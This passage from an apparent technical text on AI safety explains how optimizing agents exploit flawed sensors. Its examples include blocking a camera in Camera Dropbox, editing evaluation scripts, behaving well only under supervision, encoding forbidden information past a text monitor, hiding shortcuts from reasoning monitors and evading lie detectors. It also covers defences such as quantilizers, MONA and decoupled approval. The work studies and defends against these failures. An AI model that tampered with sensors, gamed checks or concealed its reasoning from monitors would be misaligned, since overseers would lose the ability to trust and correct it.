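where $m$ is the gain in measured reward, all rewards are in standard deviations, and $C$ compares how often the two policies visit each situation. With a correlation of 0.8 and a measured gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.2 if $C$ is 3, but slightly below zero if $C$ is 4. The guarantee doesn't cover policies that enter situations the trusted policy never visits.

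### Why the choice of distance matters

Designers more often limit a policy's departure from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is less sensitive than the coverage coefficient to large changes in rare behavior. If training raises the probability of one behavior from one in a million to 10 percent, the coverage coefficient is about 10,000, but the KL divergence is only about 1.06. That is roughly the same KL divergence as for choosing the best of seven samples.

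Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* how a penalty on KL divergence can fail. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer only slowly as they get larger, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high measured reward by occasionally producing an output with an enormous error, while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty works much better, but they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed ones.

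Light tails don't guarantee safety under plain maximization either. All the errors in the simulation by Wachi and colleagues followed a normal distribution, which has light tails, and the program still chose violations almost every time.

### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* directly limits how much it can increase the probability of any action. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=0.01$, it picks from the top 1 percent.

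Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the key property in symbols. If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most $D(a)/q$. Adding this up over all the forbidden actions gives

$$P(\text{violation})\;\le\;\frac{\text{base rate of violations}}{q}.$$

If the base policy breaks the intended constraint 0.1 percent of the time and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer breaks it at most 10 percent of the time. The rate reaches 10 percent when every violation is in the top 1 percent.

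The main advantage of this guarantee is that it doesn't depend on a sensor. It covers violations that the sensor misses and ones that nobody has thought of, as long as the base policy rarely commits them. It also covers indirect routes, such as starting a second, unrestricted optimizer, if the base policy would almost never do that. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, notes that quantilizers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on cost.

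But 10 percent is a high violation rate. Lowering it to 0.1 percent with the same $q$ would require a base policy that breaks the constraint at most once in 100,000 actions. An engineer could raise $q$ instead, but then the quantilizer would behave more like the base policy and lose more of the benefit of search. Someone also has to supply a base policy that is both safe and good at the task.

The guarantee gets weaker if the quantilizer makes many decisions in a row. Suppose a violation takes three steps, and the base policy takes each one with probability 0.01. It would complete all three once in a million runs. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ that chooses each step separately could complete them every time, if each step ranks in the top 1 percent. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but the quantilizer then needs many complete plans to choose from.

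Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores, using recordings of human play as the base. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, so a policy trained on the score fell over. In another, a pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The third involved driving a car out of a valley. Quantilizers did better than full optimization on all three tasks. Compared with simple imitation of the human players, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two.

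The theory gave a guarantee for only one of the three, Pinball, so it was a poor guide to these results. Carey points out that the programs had only samples of human play and learned an approximation of the quantilizer from them.

### What limited search leaves in place

Neither coverage control nor a quantilizer can identify a missed violation. If an engineer turned off the search and returned a random response that passed the filter, violations would still occur at the contamination rate, which was about 9 percent in the language-model experiment. Reducing that rate requires a filter that misses fewer violations or a language model that produces fewer of them.

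The guarantees for filtered sampling also assume that the candidates come independently from a fixed policy. That assumption fails for an agent that revises a response after seeing its safety score, and for a policy trained against a text monitor. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such feedback would amplify errors more strongly, but they didn't test this. Training can also change the base policy that later limits are measured against. If it raises the share of outputs that are missed violations from 0.1 to 5 percent, a rule that no output may become more than four times as likely allows that share to reach 20 percent.

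## When the agent can block the sensor or tell when it is watching

Coverage control and quantilizers limit how hard a system searches for a sensor's errors, but they don't stop it from creating new ones. A robot that can move objects can put one in front of the camera, which then misses violations it would otherwise have caught. This is *sensor tampering*, acting on a sensor or its view so that it fails to register a violation. A policy whose observations reveal when somebody is measuring can get much the same result without tampering, by keeping to the constraint only at those times.

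### A robot, a hole and a camera

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a toy model of sensor tampering. A robot moves on a small grid that has six blocks on it and a hole in the bottom right corner. Its designers want it to push one block into the hole and stop. A camera in the bottom left corner points along the bottom row at the hole, and a controller switches the robot off as soon as the camera detects a block in the hole.

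The robot gets a reward of 1 for having a block in the hole, but the signal is noisy, and each block has only a 0.99 chance of producing the reward. With $n$ blocks in the hole, the chance of getting it is

$$1-0.01^{n}.$$

One block gives 0.99 and two give 0.9999, so the second block adds 0.0099. The sixth adds about one ten-billionth. The robot receives a tiny penalty for each step it takes. If the second block takes ten extra steps, it is worth pushing as long as the penalty per step is less than about 0.001.

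The camera prevents this by ending the run after one block, but the robot can get around it:

1. Push a block into the bottom row, between the camera and the hole.
2. Push the other five blocks into the hole from above, out of the camera's view.
3. Go behind the first block and push it along the row into the hole.

The camera then detects a block in the hole, and the controller switches the robot off. The camera has registered one delivery, as it would have if the robot had done what the designers wanted.

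The designers could have removed the incentive by penalizing extra blocks, but something would have to count them. If the camera does the counting, the robot can avoid the penalty the same way it avoids being switched off.

A robot can learn to block the camera by trial and error, without the model of the camera and of the controller's reaction that a robot that plans ahead would need. In Q-learning, a standard method, the program estimates the future reward that follows each action in each state. During early random moves, a block sometimes ends up in front of the camera by chance, and some of the runs that continue from there earn more reward than usual. The program raises its estimates for the last moves in those runs, then for the moves before them, and eventually rates the blocking push above a direct delivery.

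The robot doesn't need much freedom to block the camera. Armstrong imagined splitting it into a simple machine that pushes whichever block it is assigned and a program that only assigns the blocks. The program can assign a block, wait until the machine has pushed it in front of the camera, and then assign a different one.

*DQN agent in toy control problem* describes a working version in which a neural network learned the Q-learning estimates. Within 3,000 actions, the network seemed to have learned to deliver a block, and by 30,000 it seemed to have learned to push a block into the bottom row first. This is weak evidence, because the page gives no success rates and its author was unsure what the network had learned. The incentive to deliver a second block was also much larger than in Armstrong's model. Each delivered block had its own 0.8 chance of earning a reward, so a second block could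 add 0.8 instead of 0.0099.

### Camera Dropbox

Google DeepMind researchers later turned the toy model into an experiment called Camera Dropbox, described in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). The grid has 16 squares and two boxes, with a hole in the bottom left corner and a camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. An episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, or after 50 steps.

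The researchers also kept a second score that the agent never received. It gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each additional box. Suppose a direct delivery takes 10 steps, and blocking the camera and delivering both boxes takes 25 steps.

| | Reward the agent receives | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one box | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Block the camera and deliver both | 1.75 | −0.25 |

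Ordinary PPO training produced a policy that blocked the camera and delivered both boxes 91.5 percent of the time. It did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. Heath (2026) reports these figures in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data released by DeepMind rather than a new training run.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the *optimization horizon*, the number of future steps whose rewards count toward an action's value in training. Agents with a very short horizon and no other guidance delivered nothing, because the reward for a delivery was too many steps away. Longer horizons made the agents better at the task but also more likely to block the camera.

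### Control incentives

An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could score higher by controlling that variable. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, show how to find such incentives before training anything. They draw a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. The diagram allows a control incentive over a variable $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision to $X$ and from there to its score. In Camera Dropbox, one such path is

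$$\text{push a box}\;\to\;\text{camera's view}\;\to\;\text{episode continues}\;\to\;\text{later reward}.$$

The underlying definition compares the agent's score, $U$, with a hypothetical score, $U_{X_d}$. The hypothetical score is what the agent would get if it behaved the same way but $X$ took the value that a different decision $d$ would have given it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that, roughly speaking, the agent can gain from controlling $X$, or lose from being unable to, if the two scores differ for some $d$.

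For example, an agent might deliver boxes by the shortest route until the episode ends. With a clear view, the camera ends the episode after one box. If the agent's behavior stayed the same but the camera's view were changed to what it would have been with something in the way, the agent would deliver a second box and earn another point. The agent therefore has a control incentive over the view.

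A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. If each step lowered the score of Armstrong's robot by 0.01, ten extra steps would lose 0.1 and gain only 0.0099, so blocking the camera would lower its total score. The absence of a path is more informative, because an agent can't raise its score through a variable that doesn't affect the score.

The horizon matters because blocking the camera takes a few steps and earns nothing at the time. It leads to a reward only when the agent delivers the second box, perhaps 20 steps later. Training that counts only the next five steps misses that reward, while training with a horizon of 50 steps includes it.

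Designers can sometimes remove an unwanted incentive by changing the score. Everitt and colleagues consider a program that recommends posts and is scored by how many clicks they get. Posts change people's opinions, and opinions affect what people click on, so the program has an incentive to make its users more predictable. If the program is instead scored by the clicks a model predicts from users' original opinions, changing those opinions no longer raises its score.

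### When the evaluator is a file

When a language model writes software, the sensor may be a file it can edit. For example, an agent training a classifier often works in a folder that also contains the script that computes the classifier's test score. The agent can then raise the score by changing the script instead of improving the classifier. The score here is a reward, but the agent could edit a safety check in the same folder just as easily.

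In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this with three tasks: predicting credit risk, recognizing images and classifying the sentiment of text. The prompt asked the agents to improve the score and didn't mention tampering. In half of the runs, the agents changed the evaluation script or the way it reported the score. These edits raised the reported scores above the true ones when the benchmark used the edited script, but had no effect when it used a clean copy from outside the folder.

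The 50 percent figure is weak evidence about agents in general. It pools two agent designs that ran equally often, and it was the same for both language models, as it would be if one design always edited the script and the other never did. Any edit to the evaluation script also counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, were very weak by 2026 standards.

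The results for protection are clearer. The researchers wrote an attack program that tried both to change the evaluator and to read the hidden test data during training. They ran it 120 times with each model under each kind of protection.

| Protection | Changing the evaluator | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always worked | Always worked |
| Clean evaluator outside the folder | Never worked | Always worked |
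| No access to test data during training | Always worked | Never worked |
| Both | Never worked | Never worked |

The clean evaluator made the agents' runs about 25 to 31 percent longer, but in control runs where nothing edited the code, both protections together added only about 2 percent. The benchmark may miss some attacks, because its log doesn't cover files read by other programs the agent starts.

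### Good behavior only while measured

Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in self-copying computer programs, once tried to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared, so they seemed dead during the test and copied quickly afterwards.

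Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the programs evolved to use their faster code only some of the time. A program that used it half the time had an even chance of passing, and if it passed, it still had an advantage over its slower competitors. Repeating the test would have helped only partly, because although only 3 percent of such programs would pass five tests in a row, 59 percent of programs that used the fast code a tenth of the time would. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each family line in the normal environment and removing programs that would have copied themselves faster than their ancestors.

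The remaining programs were fast only outside the test because the test had removed any that were fast during it, not because they planned to deceive anyone.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small test in which a robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A shortcut crosses a forbidden square. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the robot can tell when. It loses 30 points for crossing the square only if the supervisor is there. In the version that *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes, taking the shortcut unsupervised earns 47 points, but only 17 under a hidden score that always applies the penalty. If the safe route takes seven steps, the rewards are as follows.

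| | Supervisor present | Supervisor absent |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 17 | 47 |
| Safe route | 43 | 43 |

The policy with the highest reward takes the safe route when the supervisor is present and the shortcut otherwise. Leike and colleagues tried two learning methods that were standard at the time. In tests of this kind, both learned to earn the visible reward well, but their hidden scores were poor.

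One suggested remedy is random inspection. If the chance of an inspection is $p$ and the robot can't tell when one is happening, the shortcut earns $47-30p$ on average, so the safe route is better whenever $p$ is above about 13 percent. This fails if anything the robot observes reveals the inspection. Ofria's first test failed because its inputs revealed that it was a test.

Another remedy is to give the agent no feedback on unsupervised actions, so that it never learns that they go unpunished. *Parenting* (2019) trained an agent only with the supervisor present, then removed the supervisor. In 96 of 100 trials, the agent still took the best safe route. In the other four, it ran into a wall, apparently because the grid looked different without the supervisor. The method relies on the agent treating the two situations alike, which is less likely if much else changes when the supervisor is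 absent.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the supervisor test to language models without explaining the rules. The models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 28.1 points by the visible score and 13.4 by the hidden one. A model that always crosses the square goes unpunished half the time, which alone would produce a gap of 15 points, so the difference in scores doesn't show that GPT-5-mini misbehaves only when nobody is watching.

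They also trained some smaller models on the visible reward, and the averages suggest worse behavior. The largest, with 14 billion parameters, averaged about 40 points on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one. If the rewards were the same as in the original test, a model that always took the shortcut could average at most 32, halfway between 17 and 47. In that case, this model must have avoided the forbidden square in most supervised episodes, and the 15-point gap implies that it kept crossing the square when unsupervised. The figures are approximate, and training ended before the results had fully settled.

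People deliberately programmed Volkswagen's diesel cars to behave one way during emissions tests and another way on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that recognized official tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure. The full emissions controls ran only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency said there were about 482,000 of these cars in the United States. The laboratory's instruments had measured the exhaust correctly. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable equipment to measure the exhaust during ordinary driving, which the software didn't recognize as a test.

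### Protecting the sensor

The simplest repair to Armstrong's model is to switch the robot off when anything obstructs the camera's view, as well as when a block falls into the hole. Obstructing the camera would then end the run before the robot had received any reward. More generally, engineers can treat a missing reading as a violation.

This rule causes false alarms. In Armstrong's grid, pushing a single block along the bottom row is a good way to deliver it, but the block obstructs the camera on its way to the hole, so the robot would have to deliver it from above. In a real building, people walk past cameras and lenses get dirty, so the robot would often stop unnecessarily.

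The controller must also distinguish a blocked view from an empty one. A photograph of an empty hole, held in front of the lens, might pass as an empty view. Forbidding obstruction can therefore lead the agent to the closest strategy that is still allowed, such as turning the camera slightly or switching off the light.

A second sensor helps if the agent can't defeat both in the same way. Leike and colleagues describe a robot that earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head. They point out that an agent with several sources of information about the plants could notice when one disagrees with the rest and ignore that one. Two cameras in the same room are less useful because both fail when the lights go out.

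Redundancy also makes tampering take longer. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of Camera Dropbox with four partly transparent boxes, in which agents needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes they needed, the longer the horizon could be before they began to tamper. But with 1 point at stake and a penalty of 0.01 per step, tampering still increases the agent's total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps, which is twice the length of a whole episode.

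A controller could instead simulate the robot's behavior and intervene before anything goes wrong. Armstrong considered this and saw that it fails once the robot can simulate the controller too, because each program would need the other's result before it could finish its own calculation.

### Judging predicted states by the present constraint

Some remedies try to remove the agent's reason to tamper. In a second paper from 2021, Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed that an agent that plans by predicting what will happen should score each predicted future with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function.

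The same idea applies to constraints. Suppose a robot has a speed limit of 1 meter per second and can edit the file that contains the limit. If the robot expects to be judged by whatever the file contains later, it can gain by changing the limit to 5 and then driving at 4. If the program checks the robot's plan against the present limit, driving at 4 is a violation whether or not the robot edits the file first, so the robot gains nothing by editing it.

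Checking a plan's predicted outcome doesn't stop the agent from blocking the camera if the constraint applies to the predicted camera image. For example, if the constraint is "no more than one block visible in the hole", a plan that blocks the camera passes because no blocks are visible in the predicted image. The constraint has to apply to the predicted positions of the blocks, which requires a model that keeps track of objects the camera can't detect. Engineers could train the model on runs with a clear view or with extra sensors, but the agent could then search for plans that the model gets wrong.

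Judging by the present constraint can also give the agent a reason to resist changes to that constraint, even when its designers are correcting a mistake. This may happen if the agent takes into account that a changed constraint would change its later behavior.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that lets the agent tamper but stops training from rewarding it for doing so. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor scores the other, called the query. Training uses only that score.

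Suppose an agent can do its task, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next score the supervisor sends. The agent currently presses it 20 percent of the time.

| Action | True score | Average score in ordinary training | Average score with decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 2 |

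In ordinary training, the 10 extra points always go to pressing the button, so the policy learns to press it more. With decoupling, the agent is equally likely to press the button whichever action is the query. Both actions' scores therefore rise by 2 on average, and doing the task still scores 1 point higher on average, even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering in a given state adds the same amount to the score of every query. A blocked camera doesn't fit this assumption well, because it raises only the scores of actions that the supervisor would have marked down after checking the hole. Some kinds of tampering defeat any learning method. For instance, if the agent replaces every score with the same number, the scores contain no information.

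The supervisor also has to judge an action's long-term effects, because training considers only one action at a time. In experiments in a simulated 3D world, ordinary agents learned to tamper, while decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well. A program supplied the approval scores, so the experiments don't show how well people would judge long-term effects.

### MONA

Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) also relies on judgments of single actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favors actions that lead to high reward later, even if nobody understands why they do. MONA ignores later rewards and trains the policy to choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

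$$r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward in state $s$ and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

Suppose the agent in Camera Dropbox is eight steps from delivering a box. A step toward delivery leaves seven more, so a perfect overseer values it at $1-0.07=0.93$. A step that starts to block the camera might leave twelve, so its value would be 0.88. Both steps carry the same immediate penalty of 0.01, so the agent heads for the hole. Neither estimate includes the extra point for a second box.

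Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive over states and rewards beyond the current step. In training with PPO and perfect approval, the agent never blocked the camera and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. When they started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA removed that behavior in about as many steps as it takes to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering that it can block the camera.

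They also tested MONA on a language model that wrote its own sensor. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. When the problem was to sort a list, it repeated the same test ten times with a list already in order, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA version received the same feedback but wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

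MONA protects only against exploits that need more than one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Similarly, in Camera Dropbox, if the agent somehow ended up beside the hole with the camera blocked, one box delivered and the other ready to push, it would immediately earn a point for pushing the second box in. MONA removes only the incentive to set up that situation. The agent also has an incentive to influence the overseer, for example by making a bad action look good.

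### Where the approval comes from

MONA loses its advantage if the overseer waits to see an action's outcome before judging it. An overseer who approves whatever led to a high recorded reward will approve of blocking the camera, so the camera's readings will again affect the agent's score. In an experiment with loan applications, an exploit returned when the approval was based on letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task.

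Farquhar and colleagues consider it safest for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action. A less restrictive option is to ask them how useful the action will be if the agent continues. A prediction market might draw on more knowledge than any single overseer has, but its traders could foresee that an exploit will earn reward and raise their forecasts without explaining why.

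Because MONA relies on the overseer's approval, it has trouble learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved that move in advance. In theory, if the approval correctly predicts an expert's future results, a MONA agent does at least as well as that expert, but ordinary training will usually earn more reward. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for early 2025 systems and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

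The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, which designers don't have for a real task. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good results without tampering. But very noisy approval led to more tampering than no approval.

Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the chance that an action belonged to intended behavior, and another estimated the chance that it belonged to an exploit. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

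The absence of tampering isn't very reassuring here, because an agent that rarely delivers one box is unlikely to block the camera and deliver two. Heath's best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might teach the agent to do the task or might bring the camera-blocking back.

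## When the sensor reads text: monitors and content filters

The agent in Camera Dropbox had to push a box across a grid to hide a second delivery from the camera. A language model can get past a sensor that reads its text just by writing something different. Developers still rely on such sensors, because text is most of what a language model produces and another model can check far more of it than people can read.

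### How a classifier becomes a constraint

Developers can use a text classifier during or after training. During training, they subtract a penalty based on its score from the reward, as in the Lagrangian method.

The classifier can instead filter requests or responses after training. Unlike a training penalty, a filter doesn't change which responses the model tends to write, or how often it writes violations the classifier misses. But choosing among the responses that pass the filter can still favor those violations, as it did in the Llama Guard experiment.

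Small classifiers called *probes* read the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a prompt, rather than the text itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used them to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. A probe adds little computation because the model has already done most of it. Pairing probes with a language model instructed to classify the prompts gave the best accuracy with little computation, and the findings informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in its Gemini products.

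A text classifier measures what a model writes, but the intended constraint is often on what it does. Suppose a coding model can always earn a reward of 1 by taking a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the problem, but earns 0.6 on average if it tries to solve the problem properly. The model writes out its reasoning first, and a monitor deducts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

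| Behavior | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Proper attempt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

With the penalty, a proper attempt scores higher than a shortcut the model mentions, but a silent shortcut scores highest. A larger penalty wouldn't change this, because silent shortcuts don't incur it. The result also depends on what the model tries during training. If it mentions every shortcut it takes, there are no silent ones to reinforce, and the penalty may work as intended.

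### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested a monitor of this kind alongside their camera experiment. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviewed invented applications for $5,000 loans, and the applicant's nationality was not supposed to affect the decision. The model first summarized the relevant facts, leaving out nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary.

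The researchers designed the data so that nationality would predict the label. They labeled each application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30 percent of the labels. They then made every applicant labeled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labeled "reject" English. A model that only compares income with expenses can therefore match 70 percent of the labels, while one that uses nationality can match them all.

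Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which stayed fixed during training, monitored the summaries. It rated each one from 0, for no reference to nationality, to 10, for a summary that used nationality to guide the decision. Each point reduced the model's reward by 0.1. If a correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0, knowing the nationality would add 0.3 to the average reward. An explicit mention, which the monitor was instructed to rate at 7 or more, would reduce the reward by at least 0.7, more than the model would gain. A summary that conveyed nationality without the monitor detecting it would gain the full 0.3.

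Farquhar and colleagues trained some models with ordinary reinforcement learning and others with MONA, which trains each step only on its own immediate evaluation. They gave both groups the same feedback and repeated each kind of training five times.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's penalty, out of 1 | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Score on loan decisions | Higher than is possible without using nationality | About the highest possible without using nationality |
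| Score after changing only the nationality | Much lower | About the same |

The smallest penalty above zero was 0.1, so an average below 0.002 means the monitor detected some trace of nationality in fewer than one summary in 50. By that measure, both groups almost always satisfied the constraint.

The last row of the table comes from an independent measurement, in which the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct answer the same. The scores of the ordinarily trained models fell sharply, so nationality was affecting their decisions. Since these models decided from the summaries alone, the summaries must have conveyed nationality in a form the monitor didn't recognize. With MONA, the reward for a summary didn't depend on the decision that followed, so training didn't encourage the model to include nationality.

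A mistake in one experiment suggests that the penalty didn't teach the models to hide nationality. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same. The ordinarily trained model still didn't mention nationality, but its summaries still conveyed it.

Farquhar and colleagues think this happened because the model tended not to mention nationality before training, which limited what training could explore. The monitor gave a score of 0 to a sample summary from the start of training, which fits this explanation. With the sign reversed, an explicit mention would have earned at least 0.7 extra reward, but the model didn't learn to make one.

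The experiment is therefore good evidence that a monitor can report almost no violations while the forbidden information determines the outcome. It's weak evidence that penalizing mentions of that information causes concealment, because the concealment also appeared when mentions were rewarded. The reward for correct decisions is a more likely cause.

MONA's advantage disappeared when the researchers based its approval on outcomes. In this version, a fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. Nationality soon affected the decisions again. The fixed copy made more correct decisions when summaries conveyed nationality, even though nobody had trained it to look for that information.

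The researchers also used a fixed decision-maker to study how the concealment developed under ordinary training. At first, the summaries conveyed nationality in a way that required little coordination between the two steps. Later, the model learned a more effective method that depended on both steps.

Agents trained together don't always keep using hidden communication, even when it's profitable. In an experiment with two agents bidding in a series of auctions, the agents could have earned more by agreeing on who would win each one. During training they tried several ways of exchanging information, some of them coded, and earned more when they did. But they always returned to bidding against each other. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the training setup, so the result may not apply to other systems.

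They also warn that training against a monitor can make unintended behavior harder to detect. In their hypothetical example, an agent trained to make money starts sending malicious software to people. A basic scanner would probably detect this at first. If developers then penalized the agent for each detection, it might learn to get the same software past the scanner.

### A penalty on written reasoning

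Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of cheating. In October 2026, when it released a new model, Google said it had mistakenly applied a penalty to this reasoning in one training run (Dragan and Popa, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, 2026). The penalty was for taking shortcuts, but it also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning.

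Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives figures on shortcuts during the model's training in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common, while terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the text. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

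If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, the numbers for every 100 shortcuts at the start would be roughly as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61 percent drop is in the count of terms, which can fall much further than the number of shortcuts the model mentions. A developer who tracked only those terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

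Google also did a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is much stronger evidence that a penalty caused concealment than the loan experiment, where reversing the penalty made no real difference.

However, the affected run was small and wasn't part of any production model. It's also unclear from the figures whether the penalty reduced shortcuts, since shortcuts might have increased even more without it. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

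Models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning, and the more control a model has, the less reassuring it is to find nothing suspicious there. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, still has more of this control than any current model, according to the CoTControl benchmark. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

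### When a lie detector produces honesty

Training a model with a lie detector can make it honest or make it better at lying undetected. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies when each happens.

The experiment used a program to simulate a company's two kinds of human raters. Expensive raters can recognize lies and prefer the truth, while cheap raters miss the lies and prefer them. The company pays expensive raters to label 5 percent of the examples, then uses those labels to train a lie detector that reads a model's internal activations. Cheap raters handle the rest, except for anything the detector flags, which goes to an expensive rater.

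The researchers built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one example, an assistant's instructions include a log of an incident in which an app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful response describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. The researchers counted a response as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the information the assistant had.

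A truthful response was worth 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. If the detector catches a fraction $p$ of lies, the average value of a lie is

$$2(1-p)-p=2-3p.$$

A lie is worth less on average than the truth whenever the chance of detection, $p$, is above one third. If a detector caught a random 80 percent of lies, a lie would be worth −0.4 on average, and lying would be a bad choice. But if a model can find lies the detector always misses, each one is worth 2, and lying is the best choice. The detector makes honesty the better choice only if the model can't find such lies or doesn't look for them.

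Cundy and Gleave identify three factors that determine the result:

- **Exploration.** A method called GRPO has the model write its own responses and reinforces the higher-scoring ones. Some of the resulting models evaded the detector and lied more than 85 percent of the time. Another method, DPO, trains on a fixed set of responses, so the model has less chance to discover lies the detector misses. With realistic detectors, models trained with DPO lied less than 25 percent of the time.
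- **Detector accuracy.** With a detector that caught enough of the lies, GRPO also produced honest models.
- **Distance from the original model.** A strong enough penalty on KL divergence also led to honesty. The original model was already fairly honest.

The second factor depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. When the researchers set the threshold so that the detector almost never flagged a truthful response, it caught about 35 percent of lies. When they let it flag 25 percent of truthful responses, it caught 99.8 percent of lies. Every false alarm sends an honest response to an expensive rater, so a company has a financial reason to choose a threshold that misses more lies, and training could then teach the model to evade the detector instead of being honest.

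Some features of the experiment may limit how far its results apply. The language models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The detector always read the activations of the original model, so the model in training could evade it only by changing what it wrote. A detector that read the activations of the model in training could also fail if those activations changed. Another language model, GPT-4o, classified the final responses as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human judgments 91 percent of the time.

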